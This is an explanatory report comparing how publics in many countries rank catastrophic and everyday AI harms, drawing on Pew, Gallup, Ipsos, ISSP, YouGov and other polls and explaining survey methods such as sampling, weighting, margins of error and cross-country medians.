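# How publics in different countries rank catastrophic and everyday AI harms

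## What it means to rank AI harms, and how surveys measure it

Pollsters now ask adults in dozens of countries what they know about artificial intelligence (AI), what they hope for from it and which of its harms they fear. Large shares of people in many of those countries say they worry, but poll results differ on who worries most and about what.

Two international surveys came out within five days of each other in September 2026. The first, by the Pew Research Center in Washington, covered 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In 34 of them, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). The second, by the polling company Gallup, found that optimism outweighed concern across a different set of 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally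 Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of those, more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

The two surveys also disagree on where people worry about AI. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) quotes Diego-Rosell calling worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon", although negative feelings also outweighed positive ones in Egypt and Palestine. In Pew's survey, South Korea tied with Australia for the most pessimistic view of jobs, at 76%. Yet a year earlier, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that South Koreans were the least worried of 25 publics about AI in daily life.

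These results can all be true because the questions differ. Someone may expect layoffs and still enjoy using a chatbot. Pew's general question also allows only one answer (more concerned, more excited, or equally both), while Gallup asks about each feeling separately, so a person who is both happy and worried is counted in both groups.

Anyone who claims public support for international AI rules has to decide which of these pictures to rely on. Legitimacy can mean either that the people affected by a rule or institution accept it as rightful, or that it deserves their acceptance. Surveys can measure acceptance, but deciding whether a rule deserves it also requires argument.

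### Catastrophic and everyday harms

A catastrophic AI harm is harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems. An everyday AI harm is harm to people's ordinary lives, such as job loss, privacy loss, fraud, false information or unfair decisions. Everyday harms can still be severe, as when a pensioner loses a lifetime's savings to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice.

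Several harms can be everyday or catastrophic, depending on their size. Using AI to break into a bank account is fraud, but using similar tools to shut down a national power grid in winter could kill a great many people. A military targeting system may pick out the wrong house, or it may help turn a border clash into a nuclear war. Mass unemployment is harder to classify. Losing a job is an everyday harm, however many people lose theirs. But if machines did nearly all the work, people might also lose the bargaining power they would need to take decisions back from the machines, which would be close to a permanent loss of control.

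Respondents also mix catastrophic and everyday harms. Gallup tested its draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes one South African who took pride in ChatGPT as his company's 15th employee but was uneasy about job losses in his country. He also said, "This thing is gonna kill us", and one reason he gave was that it has so much personal information. A pollster would have to classify his answer under jobs, privacy and death.

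It is safest to classify a survey question by the outcome its wording states, not the worst outcome a reader can imagine. A Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026 asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could "threaten human survival", which is plainly a question about catastrophe. A question about "cyberattacks" or "misuse by criminals" that doesn't specify the scale of the harm could concern either catastrophic or everyday harm, and two respondents who give the same answer may have very different events in mind.

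### Level, rank and salience

A poll can measure three things that news reports often conflate. The level of concern is the share of people who say they worry about a harm. A harm's rank is its place when the same people's worries are ordered from greatest to least. Salience is how important an issue seems to people compared with the other problems they face.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that pollsters ask people in two countries whether they worry about each of five AI harms:

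| Harm | Country A: worried | Country A: rank | Country B: worried | Country B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 85% | 1 | 35% | 3 |
| Job loss | 80% | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| False information | 75% | 3 | 25% | 5 |
| Loss of control | 70% | 4 | 45% | 1 |
| Privacy loss | 60% | 5 | 30% | 4 |

Suppose 70% of people in country A worry about loss of control of AI, but it ranks fourth among AI harms there, while in country B fewer than half worry about it and it ranks first. Suppose pollsters also ask for the most important problem facing the country, and in each place 2% of people name something related to AI, while most name prices or crime. AI then has low salience in both countries, regardless of how many people worry about loss of control or where it ranks. Pollsters would miss this if they asked only about AI.

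Levels depend on which answers the analyst counts. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were very concerned about human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. The level is therefore 73% if "somewhat" counts and 38% if it doesn't. A low level can also mean that people have no view rather than that they are calm. TechSpot notes that in Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure about AI's effect on jobs than expected fewer jobs. Levels also vary with response style, meaning habits such as agreeing with most statements or choosing extreme options, which differ between people and countries.

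That last problem affects ranks less, since a habit of agreeing tends to raise every item on the list together. But ranks depend on which harms are listed. A harm in fourth place out of five would drop to sixth if the pollster split "fraud" into three equally worrying scams. Ranks also depend on the method of ranking. The table above orders harms by how many people worry about them at all, so a mild worry counts as much as dread. If the pollster had asked each person in country A to pick the single worst harm, loss of control might well have come first.

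A survey's answer options can affect its results as much as its subject does. Roser compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, including 37% in Pew's. Gallup's draft question asked people whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, but those in the test interviews resisted the choice. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Lau and Nugroho also found that most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots. This affects any ranking of harms, because someone who pictures ChatGPT may not be thinking of weapons or power grids.

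Researchers can use this sensitivity by deliberately varying the wording. In a conjoint experiment, people judge proposals whose features vary at random, such as treaties with different members and penalties, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature.

### Who answers, and how

The sample is the first thing that determines whether a poll describes a country or only the people who answered. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Pew's American panel comes close to this. Pew writes to randomly selected home addresses and asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to take part.

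Random selection does not guarantee a representative group of respondents, because most people decline to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the losses at each step for a March 2026 survey. About 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those Pew then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 87% of the members sampled for that survey completed it. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%.

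Pollsters partly correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting the answers. If graduates make up 40% of a sample but only 20% of the population, each graduate's answer counts for half and everyone else's for one and a third. Pew weights its American sample by age, education, race, religion, party and frequency of internet use, among other things. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. If people who distrust technology also tend to ignore surveys, more trusting people of the same age and education will be counted in their place.

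An online panel, by contrast, is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys online. Pew's panel members also mostly answer online, but nobody can volunteer to join. Roser excludes polls of people who signed up themselves, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its own panel.

Another drawback of online panels is that in poorer countries they tend to be more urban, educated and connected than the population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about the Nigerian respondents in a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, though it adds that the differences between countries in that survey remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Nigerian optimism about AI does not seem to be purely a product of online sampling. In Pew's national sample,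 Nigerians split almost evenly on whether AI would bring more jobs or fewer, while in nearly every other country pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists.

Interview methods also differ by country. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, all of them rich, and face to face in ten, of which only Israel is rich. Face-to-face interviews reach people who have no internet connection and perhaps no telephone. But people may give more polite answers to a visitor at the door than to a web page, so some of the gap between rich and poorer countries could come from the interview method. The size of that effect on questions about AI is hard to judge.

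### Margins of error and the median country

A margin of error is how far a survey result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.7 for the 3,507 in Pew's American survey. Pew reports 1.9 because weighting makes a sample slightly less precise.

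When two harms rank close together, their order may be due to chance. Suppose that among 1,000 people surveyed, 12% worry about fraud but not job loss, and 10% worry about job loss but not fraud. Fraud leads by 2 percentage points, but the margin of error on that lead is about 2.9 points, so a second survey could easily reverse the order. Leading questions and missing responses can also distort the ranking, and the margin of error doesn't account for either.

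Pew summarizes results across countries with the median, which is the middle value when the national percentages are listed in order. Among 37 countries, that is the 19th. Each country counts once regardless of population, so India has the same weight as Greece, and the median describes a typical country rather than a typical person. Medians for different answers need not add up to 100%, because each may come from a different country. For example, TechSpot lists Pew's medians on jobs as 46% for fewer jobs, 13% for little difference, 9% for more jobs and 25% unsure, which total 93%.

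A median across countries can also mislead about rank. In a made-up example, 40% of people worry about fraud and 50% about job loss in the first country, 55% and 60% in the second, and 60% and 30% in the third. Fraud has the higher median, at 55% against 50%, even though job loss ranks higher in two of the three countries.

### Which surveys reach which countries

Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey covered 37 countries and territories on six continents in spring 2026, but not China. Pew sorts the countries it surveys into high-income and middle-income groups, following the World Bank's categories based on national income per person. The survey included no countries from the World Bank's low-income group.

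Gallup's World Poll has the widest reach, with questions about AI planned for more than 140 countries in 2026 in partnership with Microsoft. The 37 countries in the September release did not yet include Germany or France. Gallup asks only people who have heard of AI about their attitudes to it, so in countries where few people have, the results describe a minority of the population.

The market research company Ipsos runs an annual survey called the AI Monitor, which in 2025 covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries across Asia, Europe and the Americas, with South Africa as the only African country. Ipsos also gave Stanford HAI figures for China that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. The Melbourne and KPMG survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including China and three African countries (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa). It was conducted online, so the Chinese responses in these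 comparisons come mainly from people who are easy to reach on the internet.

Academic research has similar gaps. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that 28.3% dealt with the United States and 8.4% with China, while only 10.4% compared several countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) calls the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in AI surveys. Biały and colleagues also found almost no mention of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, in the empirical studies they reviewed, which run to early 2025. Most academic evidence on catastrophic harms, and nearly all of it from outside the West, is therefore very recent.

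## Surveys of overall worry about AI

The surveys with the widest reach ask how people feel about AI in general, or only about its effect on jobs. Four organisations published large surveys of this kind between July and October 2026. All four found that worry is common and that Americans worry more than people in most other countries. Their results differ for much of the rest of the world, partly because expecting a harm, worrying about it and disliking AI are different attitudes.

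### Pew on jobs, inequality and concern

For its report of 17 September 2026, Pew asked people whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, compared with a median of 46%. The US share was the third highest, after South Korea and Australia.

The share of people expecting fewer jobs was much lower in poorer countries. In Thailand and the Philippines, this was because so many people were unsure. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, TechSpot reports. The other 47% expected little difference, weren't sure or gave no answer.

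Within many middle-income countries, too, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were less certain what would happen. The definition of "better educated" depends on a country's income level. In its report on the previous year's survey, Pew Research Center (2025) counted people with upper secondary schooling as better educated in middle-income countries, but only people with postsecondary education in high-income ones.

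People who knew more about AI were also more worried about its effect on jobs. If that link is causal, worry about jobs should rise in middle-income countries as more people hear about AI. But the link could also arise because people who follow AI news may be more likely to have the office jobs that AI threatens first. The earlier research that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it overall, though they can be more worried about particular risks, and job loss could be one of these.

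Pew also found that more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, and this pessimism too was more common in richer countries. Lippert reports the same pattern for general concern about AI. A median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and 41% felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life (*Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). Across these countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 50% in the United States to 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

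The median share of people who were mainly concerned rose from 34% to 37% in a year. This is weak evidence that people changed their minds, because at least 12 of the 37 countries were not among the 25 in the earlier survey. If all 12 new countries were more worried than the old median country, the median would move from the 13th least worried country to the 19th, and so would rise even if opinion had stayed the same everywhere.

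Comparing each country with itself avoids this problem. Pew found that concern grew in some countries but not all. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) reports that it grew in Hungary, where half of people now expect AI to eliminate jobs. In the United States, the share who were mainly concerned went from 50% to 52%. If both American surveys had a margin of error near the 1.9 points that Pew gives for its March 2026 survey, the margin on the change is about 2.7 points (√(1.9² + 1.9²)), so the rise could easily be chance.

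The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs, however, grew by 7 percentage points in two years. The United States is the only country where Pew had asked this question before. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the change down by age, using a survey from late June. The share rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026 among adults under 30, and from 66% to 74% among those aged 30 to 49. It rose by only 3 points among people aged 50 to 64, to 72%, and by 5 points among those over 64, to 63%. Young Americans used to be less pessimistic than the middle-aged but are now about equally so. Such pessimism among the young is not unusual, since adults under 35 were the age group most worried about losing jobs to AI in a number of the 37 countries.

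An older Pew survey suggests that Americans have gone from being less worried than people in other countries to being more worried, though the comparison is loose. In the survey, published in September 2018, large majorities in all ten countries polled thought automation would definitely or probably cost many jobs, and the American share was the lowest, at 65% (Taipei Times, 2018). People in Greece, South Africa and Argentina were the most certain. Most people in the ten countries also expected inequality to get worse. But Pew asked about automation in general, four years before ChatGPT, and ten countries are too few to show where Americans stood in the world. It is safer to conclude only that fear for jobs was already widespread outside the rich world by 2018.

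### Gallup and Ipsos on mixed feelings

Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of the 37 places in Gallup's September results: the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories.

Gault reports that Gallup found people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more afraid of what it would do in future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Egypt and the Palestinian territories are exceptions. Use of AI and trust in it also vary widely between the 37 countries, according to Diego-Rosell. In most Western countries, worry is high but positive feelings are more common.

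Gallup asks these questions only of people who have heard of AI, so its percentages may not represent all adults in countries where many have not. If half of a country's adults had heard of AI and 60% of those felt positive about it, the published figure would be 60%, although only 30% of all adults would have said they felt positive. The other half might be more worried or less worried, or might have no opinion.

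Ipsos, like Gallup, measures positive and negative feelings separately. In its online surveys it asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited, and whether they agree that such products make them nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that across 32 countries the two shares are now almost equal. The regional averages in Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) are further apart:

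| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Europeans are no more nervous about AI than people in the Asia-Pacific region, but they are less excited, which is mostly why Europe looks more worried. Only North America differs much from the other regions in nervousness. A question like Pew's, where people must say which feeling is stronger, would group Europe with North America as the worried regions, while a question about nervousness alone would group Europe with the Asia-Pacific.

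The table also shows that many people have both feelings. In the Asia-Pacific region the two shares add up to 116%, so at least 16% of respondents there agreed with both statements. The true overlap is probably much larger, because it would be 16% only if every respondent agreed with at least one statement.

Ipsos describes attitudes as fairly stable since a jump between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI compared Ipsos's 2022 and 2025 results and found that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI had risen in many countries. That rise may now have stopped. The share fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026. But if each country had been equally likely to go up or down, 17 or more declines would occur about one time in six, so the count alone doesn't establish a worldwide reversal.

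People's general feelings about AI reflect its benefits as well as its harms, and some workers have experienced the benefits directly. Across the 32 countries, 62% of workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time in the past year. The share was 70% among those with higher incomes and 54% among those in low-income households. Generation Z, the youngest group, had the highest share of any generation at 68%, compared with 46% among baby boomers. Generation Z also overlaps with the age group that worries most about losing jobs to AI in several of the countries Pew surveyed.

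In an Ipsos survey, an average of 49% agreed that AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs and 39% disagreed, with more disagreement in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. These answers don't measure how much people worry about the environmental damage, because someone may think it is severe and still worth it.

### The International Social Survey Programme and the size of country differences

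Country averages do not show that nationality largely determines what a person thinks about AI. The best evidence on this question comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a long-running collaboration of research institutes that put the same questions to people in their own countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses the ISSP module on digital life, which covers about 42,000 adults in 29 countries.

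The institutes asked people how worried they were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. Respondents chose one of five answers, ranging from "very worried" to "not at all worried". On average across the 29 countries, about 60% were "very" or "somewhat" worried. Finland was near the bottom with roughly 43%, the Philippines was near the top with roughly 82%, and the United States was at 68%.

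Many countries are close together in the middle of the ranking, and Bautista and colleagues warn against reading small differences there as a precise order. With about 1,450 respondents per country, the margin of error is at least 2.6 points for each percentage and about 3.6 points for the difference between two countries.

The institutes also asked how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. On average, 57% were uncomfortable with the car and about half with the operation. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than most with both. A country's level of worry can also depend on how AI is used. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on surgery.

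Bautista and colleagues estimated that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers to each of the three questions. The rest comes from differences between people in the same country. This is compatible with the gap of 39 percentage points between Finland and the Philippines because of how the share is calculated.

The researchers used a logistic model, which is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes such as "worried" and "not worried". One can picture it as follows. Everyone has a hidden amount of worry, and people report being worried when theirs passes a certain threshold. A person's hidden worry is the sum of a country part, which all compatriots share, and a personal part. The model assumes that the personal part follows a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. (Variance measures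 how spread out values are, and its square root is the standard deviation.) The data determine the variance of the country part. The share of variation that lies between countries is then:

country variance / (country variance + 3.29)

Take a share of 6%, the middle of the range. The formula gives a country variance of 3.29 × 0.06 / 0.94, which is 0.21, and a standard deviation of about 0.46. To turn this into percentages, the model uses log-odds. If 60% of people worry, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. A country one standard deviation more worried than average has log-odds of 0.41 + 0.46 = 0.87, which converts back to about 70%. A country one standard deviation less worried has log-odds of −0.05, or about 49%. The result changes little across the reported range:

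| Share between countries | Country variance | Standard deviation | One standard deviation below average | One above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.42 | 50% worried | 69% worried |
| 6% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 49% worried | 70% worried |
| 7% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48% worried | 71% worried |

About two-thirds of countries should fall between the values in the last two columns, and about 95% should fall within two standard deviations of the mean. If differences between countries account for 6% of the variation, that wider range runs from 37% to 79%. Finland is inside it and the Philippines is just outside, which is about what one would expect with 29 countries. National averages can therefore differ widely even when this share is small.

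The share is small because people in any one country disagree so much. Suppose half of a group of strangers came from a country where 70% of people worry and half from one where 49% do. Someone who guessed that every stranger was worried would be right 59.5% of the time. Someone who knew each stranger's country and guessed the majority answer there would be right 60.5% of the time. Nationality barely helps predict one person's answer, even though it matters a great deal for whether a government faces a worried majority.

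The true share could be higher or lower than 5% to 7%. It could be higher because some of what looks like disagreement between individuals is noise. A person who ticks "somewhat worried" today might tick "neither" next week, and the model counts that as personal variation. The choice of countries may also lower the estimate. Of the 29 countries, only India, the Philippines and South Africa are outside the World Bank's high-income group, and none is Latin American or Arab. The true share could be lower because the institutes used different methods and collected their data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026. Some of the apparent difference between countries may be due to timing, since the earliest surveys took place before most people had used a chatbot.

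In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) looked for influences on opinion both within and across 20 economies. They considered factors such as age, sex, education, religiousness, trust in public institutions, support for science and how closely people follow science news.

### Filipino answers in two surveys

The Philippines had the highest level of worry on all three ISSP questions, with 82% worried about job losses from AI. But in Pew's survey, more Filipinos said they were unsure how AI would affect the number of jobs than said it would lead to fewer, so fewer than half expected job losses.

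The Pew and ISSP results differ partly because people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. The answer options also differ. Pew let people say that they didn't know what AI would do, while on the ISSP's five-point scale, someone who doesn't know but finds the prospect alarming can reasonably choose "somewhat worried". The ISSP question also covers machines and computer programmes as well as AI, which gives people more to worry about, though it asks about the next ten years and Pew asks about the next twenty.

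Response style could contribute, but a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation. The questions about cars and surgery used a 0-to-10 scale on which low numbers meant discomfort, so a habit of giving high or agreeable answers would have made Filipinos appear unusually comfortable. They may still have tended to choose the ends of the scale.

Americans' answers differ much less. In 2024, 68% told the ISSP that they were worried about AI taking over jobs, and about 64% told Pew that they expected fewer jobs. Answers to the two kinds of question may differ more where fewer people have already formed a view. This is only a guess from two countries' figures, but it is a reason to be careful with claims, based on a single question, that people in poorer countries are relaxed about AI.

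### An earlier survey with wider reach

None of the Pew, Ipsos and ISSP surveys includes a low-income country. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, included some. In 2019 its interviewers spoke to about 150,000 people in 142 countries, often face to face and in places with little internet access. They asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions, "often known as artificial intelligence", would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

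In 2019, around four in ten people worldwide expected AI to mostly help and three in ten expected it to mostly harm. Nearly half of North Americans expected mostly harm, compared with about one in ten East Asians, so the contrast between worried North Americans and hopeful East Asians predates ChatGPT. Latin Americans were about as likely as North Americans to expect harm in 2019, but in Ipsos's 2026 results they are the least nervous of the four regions and more often excited than nervous.

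Latin Americans may have warmed to AI once they could use it, but the two surveys also reached different people. Ipsos's online respondents there are probably more urban and educated than the population as a whole, while the World Risk Poll included people who had never been online. The questions differed too. The 2019 question made people think of robots, while the Ipsos question makes them think of products they already use. Nobody can say how much of the change is real without a recent survey that repeats the 2019 question with the same kind of sample.

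### Why general worry does not reveal rank

A single question about AI as a whole roughly measures how concerned people are, but it can't rank harms. Two countries may each have 50% of people mainly concerned about AI, one because people fear for their jobs and the other because they fear autonomous weapons. Their results would be identical, so they wouldn't help a government decide which rules to write first.

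South Korea's pessimism about jobs and its low general concern a year earlier suggest that general concern is also not a sum of specific worries. Some South Koreans may think that the benefits of AI outweigh the loss of jobs, or that the loss matters little in an ageing country. Others may be quite worried but just as excited, and so would have chosen "equally concerned and excited". About four in ten people in the median country chose that answer, which doesn't distinguish weak feelings from strong ones.

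Questions about jobs alone show that job loss worries many people, but not whether it worries them more than fraud or loss of control. Accounts of public opinion emphasize job loss partly because pollsters have asked about it so often. If the ISSP had asked about AI-assisted scams instead of jobs, its report might have led with a figure of 60% or more for scams.

The ISSP's results for jobs (60% worried), driverless cars (57% uncomfortable) and robotic surgery (about half uncomfortable) are hard to rank because the answers are on different scales. For jobs, Bautista and colleagues counted the top two of five answers as worried. For cars and surgery, they counted scores from 0 to 3 out of 10 as uncomfortable and treated 4 as part of the middle. Counting 4 as uncomfortable would have put cars above jobs if more than about 3% of people chose that score. The jobs question is also about a change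 to society that a person can't opt out of, while the other two are about services a person could decline.

To rank harms, a pollster has to ask the same people to rate several of them on the same scale or to say which is worst.

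## Polls that ask people to compare specific harms

In June 2026 the London research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in eight advanced economies and seven emerging ones: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. (The firm has no connection to Public First Action, a political group that the AI company Anthropic backs.) The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that the poll did not cover China. Each country's sample was about 1,200 people, so national figures have a margin of error of at least 2.8 percentage points.

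Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors among the most common fears, but doesn't rank the three. They include both everyday and catastrophic harms, and "misuse" could be either. Many respondents also described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. This suggests that the fear of losing control is not just a result of pollsters offering it as an answer.

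### How important AI seems beside other problems

Public First also asked respondents about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. "AI development" doesn't name a harm, so people who chose it may have been thinking of layoffs, killer robots or a rival country's progress.

Other surveys suggest that AI is much less salient. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that promotes public awareness of AI risk, published a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems that concerned them. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* discusses a 2026 survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United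 Kingdom and seven other European countries. It describes AI as a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", meaning few people put it first but those who care about it care a great deal.

AI may have become more important to people in the year between the Seismic and Public First surveys. Public First also surveyed 15 countries, including all five of Seismic's. It asked about the next five years, which favours problems that people expect to grow over those that already trouble them, such as food prices. The share of people who choose an issue also depends on how many issues each person may choose. Someone who worries about AI, but less than about inflation and war, will name it if allowed three answers but not if allowed only one.

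The figure of "just over a third" is good evidence that many people in these countries now regard AI as a serious issue for the near future, but it does little to show that they would put it above the cost of living when they vote.

### What Americans put first

Americans gave Public First different answers from the 15 countries combined. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and job loss topped the American list. Loss of control was not among the top answers. If both lists come from the same question, people in some other countries probably rank loss of control higher than Americans do, even though Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

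Some of the difference may come from how pollsters label the harms. A criminal who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone's daughter is misusing AI, and a deepfake of a politician is misinformation. A pollster could reasonably classify the same fear under any of the three headings.

A second American poll produced a similar order. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, found that misinformation, job displacement and data privacy were the leading worries, while fewer people worried about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). These results seem to come from a survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026. Morning Consult collects data in many countries for the same report, but there it asks how much people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing, on a scale from "a lot" to "not at all". Those answers can't be used to rank harms,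 because a person can trust ChatGPT's maker and still expect AI to cause unemployment.

In the Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, yet this concern ranked below another. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, as saying that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A headline based on the same data could accurately say either that three-quarters of Americans fear for humanity's survival or that they care more about criminals than about rogue machines.

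Americans ranked human misuse of AI or false information high in all three polls, and didn't rank a catastrophic harm first in any of them. The polls don't show how people in other countries would rank the same harms.

### Where Western countries disagree

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* gives much more detail by country. In August 2025 the company surveyed people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. It asked how AI had so far affected 17 areas of life, including healthcare, job security, news, dating and crime-fighting.

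YouGov summarises the answers for each area as a net score, the share of people who see a positive effect minus the share who see a negative one. If 15% of a country's people think AI has been good for job security and 60% think it has been bad, the score is −45. Net scores make areas easy to rank, but they don't show how many people have no opinion. A score of +10 could mean 50% positive and 40% negative, or 15% positive and 5% negative.

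Job security had the worst average score across the nine countries and was also the area on which they differed most. Britain scored −56, Italy +6 and Spain +10, a gap of 66 points between Britain and Spain. The effect on creative culture had the next-largest gap, at 55 points between Britain (−25) and Spain (+30). In healthcare, where every country's score was positive, the highest and lowest scores were only 29 points apart.

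The nine-country average, which ranks job security as the worst area, is therefore misleading for Spain and Italy. People in all nine countries thought on balance that AI had harmed five areas: peace and security, dating and romance, national democracy, older generations, and news and the media. Spaniards and Italians gave job security a positive score, so at least these five areas rank below it in both countries.

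Spaniards do worry about the future of work, though. When YouGov asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, the most common answer in every country, given by between 45% and 66% of people, was that it would destroy more jobs than it created. Only 6% to 14% expected it to create more than it destroyed. The 17-area question was about effects up to August 2025, and a Spaniard could easily think that AI had helped so far but would destroy jobs later. Job loss might therefore rank near the top in Spain in a poll about future effects, even though it would rank well down the list in a poll about present ones.

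English-speaking countries were generally more negative than the five continental European ones across the 17 areas. *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* offers an explanation for similar results in the Mandate survey: the job losses that people attribute to AI have not yet begun in continental Europe, and people more easily accept a technology whose harms are still mostly hypothetical.

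YouGov's results on people's own jobs cast some doubt on this explanation. If direct experience of layoffs caused the difference, workers in English-speaking countries should be more worried about their current jobs than workers in continental Europe. But the English-speaking countries were spread fairly evenly through the ranking. Across the nine countries, only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job, and no more than 9% in any country were very worried.

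The expected difference does appear when people look further ahead. In the English-speaking countries, 33% to 36% of people worried about AI's impact on their future careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the continental ones. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figures were 40% to 49% and 23% to 38%, respectively. These differences may come more from news and political argument about AI than from what has already happened at work, although workers could also be reacting to layoffs at other firms.

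These figures also show that job loss leads many rankings mainly because people worry about its effect on society. Two-thirds of Britons expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but at most about a quarter of British workers fear for their current job. A government that used the first figure to measure personal insecurity would badly overestimate how many workers fear for their own jobs. But people can want protection for other workers, or for their children, without feeling threatened themselves.

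Concern about data centres varies in a similar way. In the Mandate survey, 63% of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news. *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* puts the European figures at a third to a half of that, or roughly 21% to 32%. Experience is a more convincing explanation here, because local campaigns against huge data centres have spread in the United States but not in Europe. Lists of AI harms that omit data centres leave out a local worry for many Americans.

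### Harms people fear and harms they have seen

Fears about the future can reflect news coverage, films or guesswork, so it helps to know which harms people say they have already experienced. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about this in an online survey of 47 countries from late 2024 to early 2025. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of people said they had experienced or witnessed harms from AI, and 64% worried about AI being used to manipulate elections.

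More respondents worried about election manipulation (64%) than said they had experienced or witnessed any harm from AI (43%). At least 21% of respondents therefore worried about election manipulation without reporting any such harm. The real share is probably higher, because some of those who reported a harm will not have worried about elections.

The fear may still be justified, because voters may never find out that a campaign used AI to deceive them. People could also report witnessing a harm that did not happen if they mistake a genuine video for a fake. About half of the respondents said they didn't feel they understood AI, or when and how organisations use it, so many would struggle to tell whether AI had caused a problem they noticed.

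The phrase "experienced or witnessed" also covers experiences of very different severity. Someone who lost everything in their bank account to a scammer with a cloned voice counts the same as someone who saw a fake photograph online and was amused by it. The 43% figure shows that contact with AI's harms is common, but it is a poor measure of how badly people have suffered.

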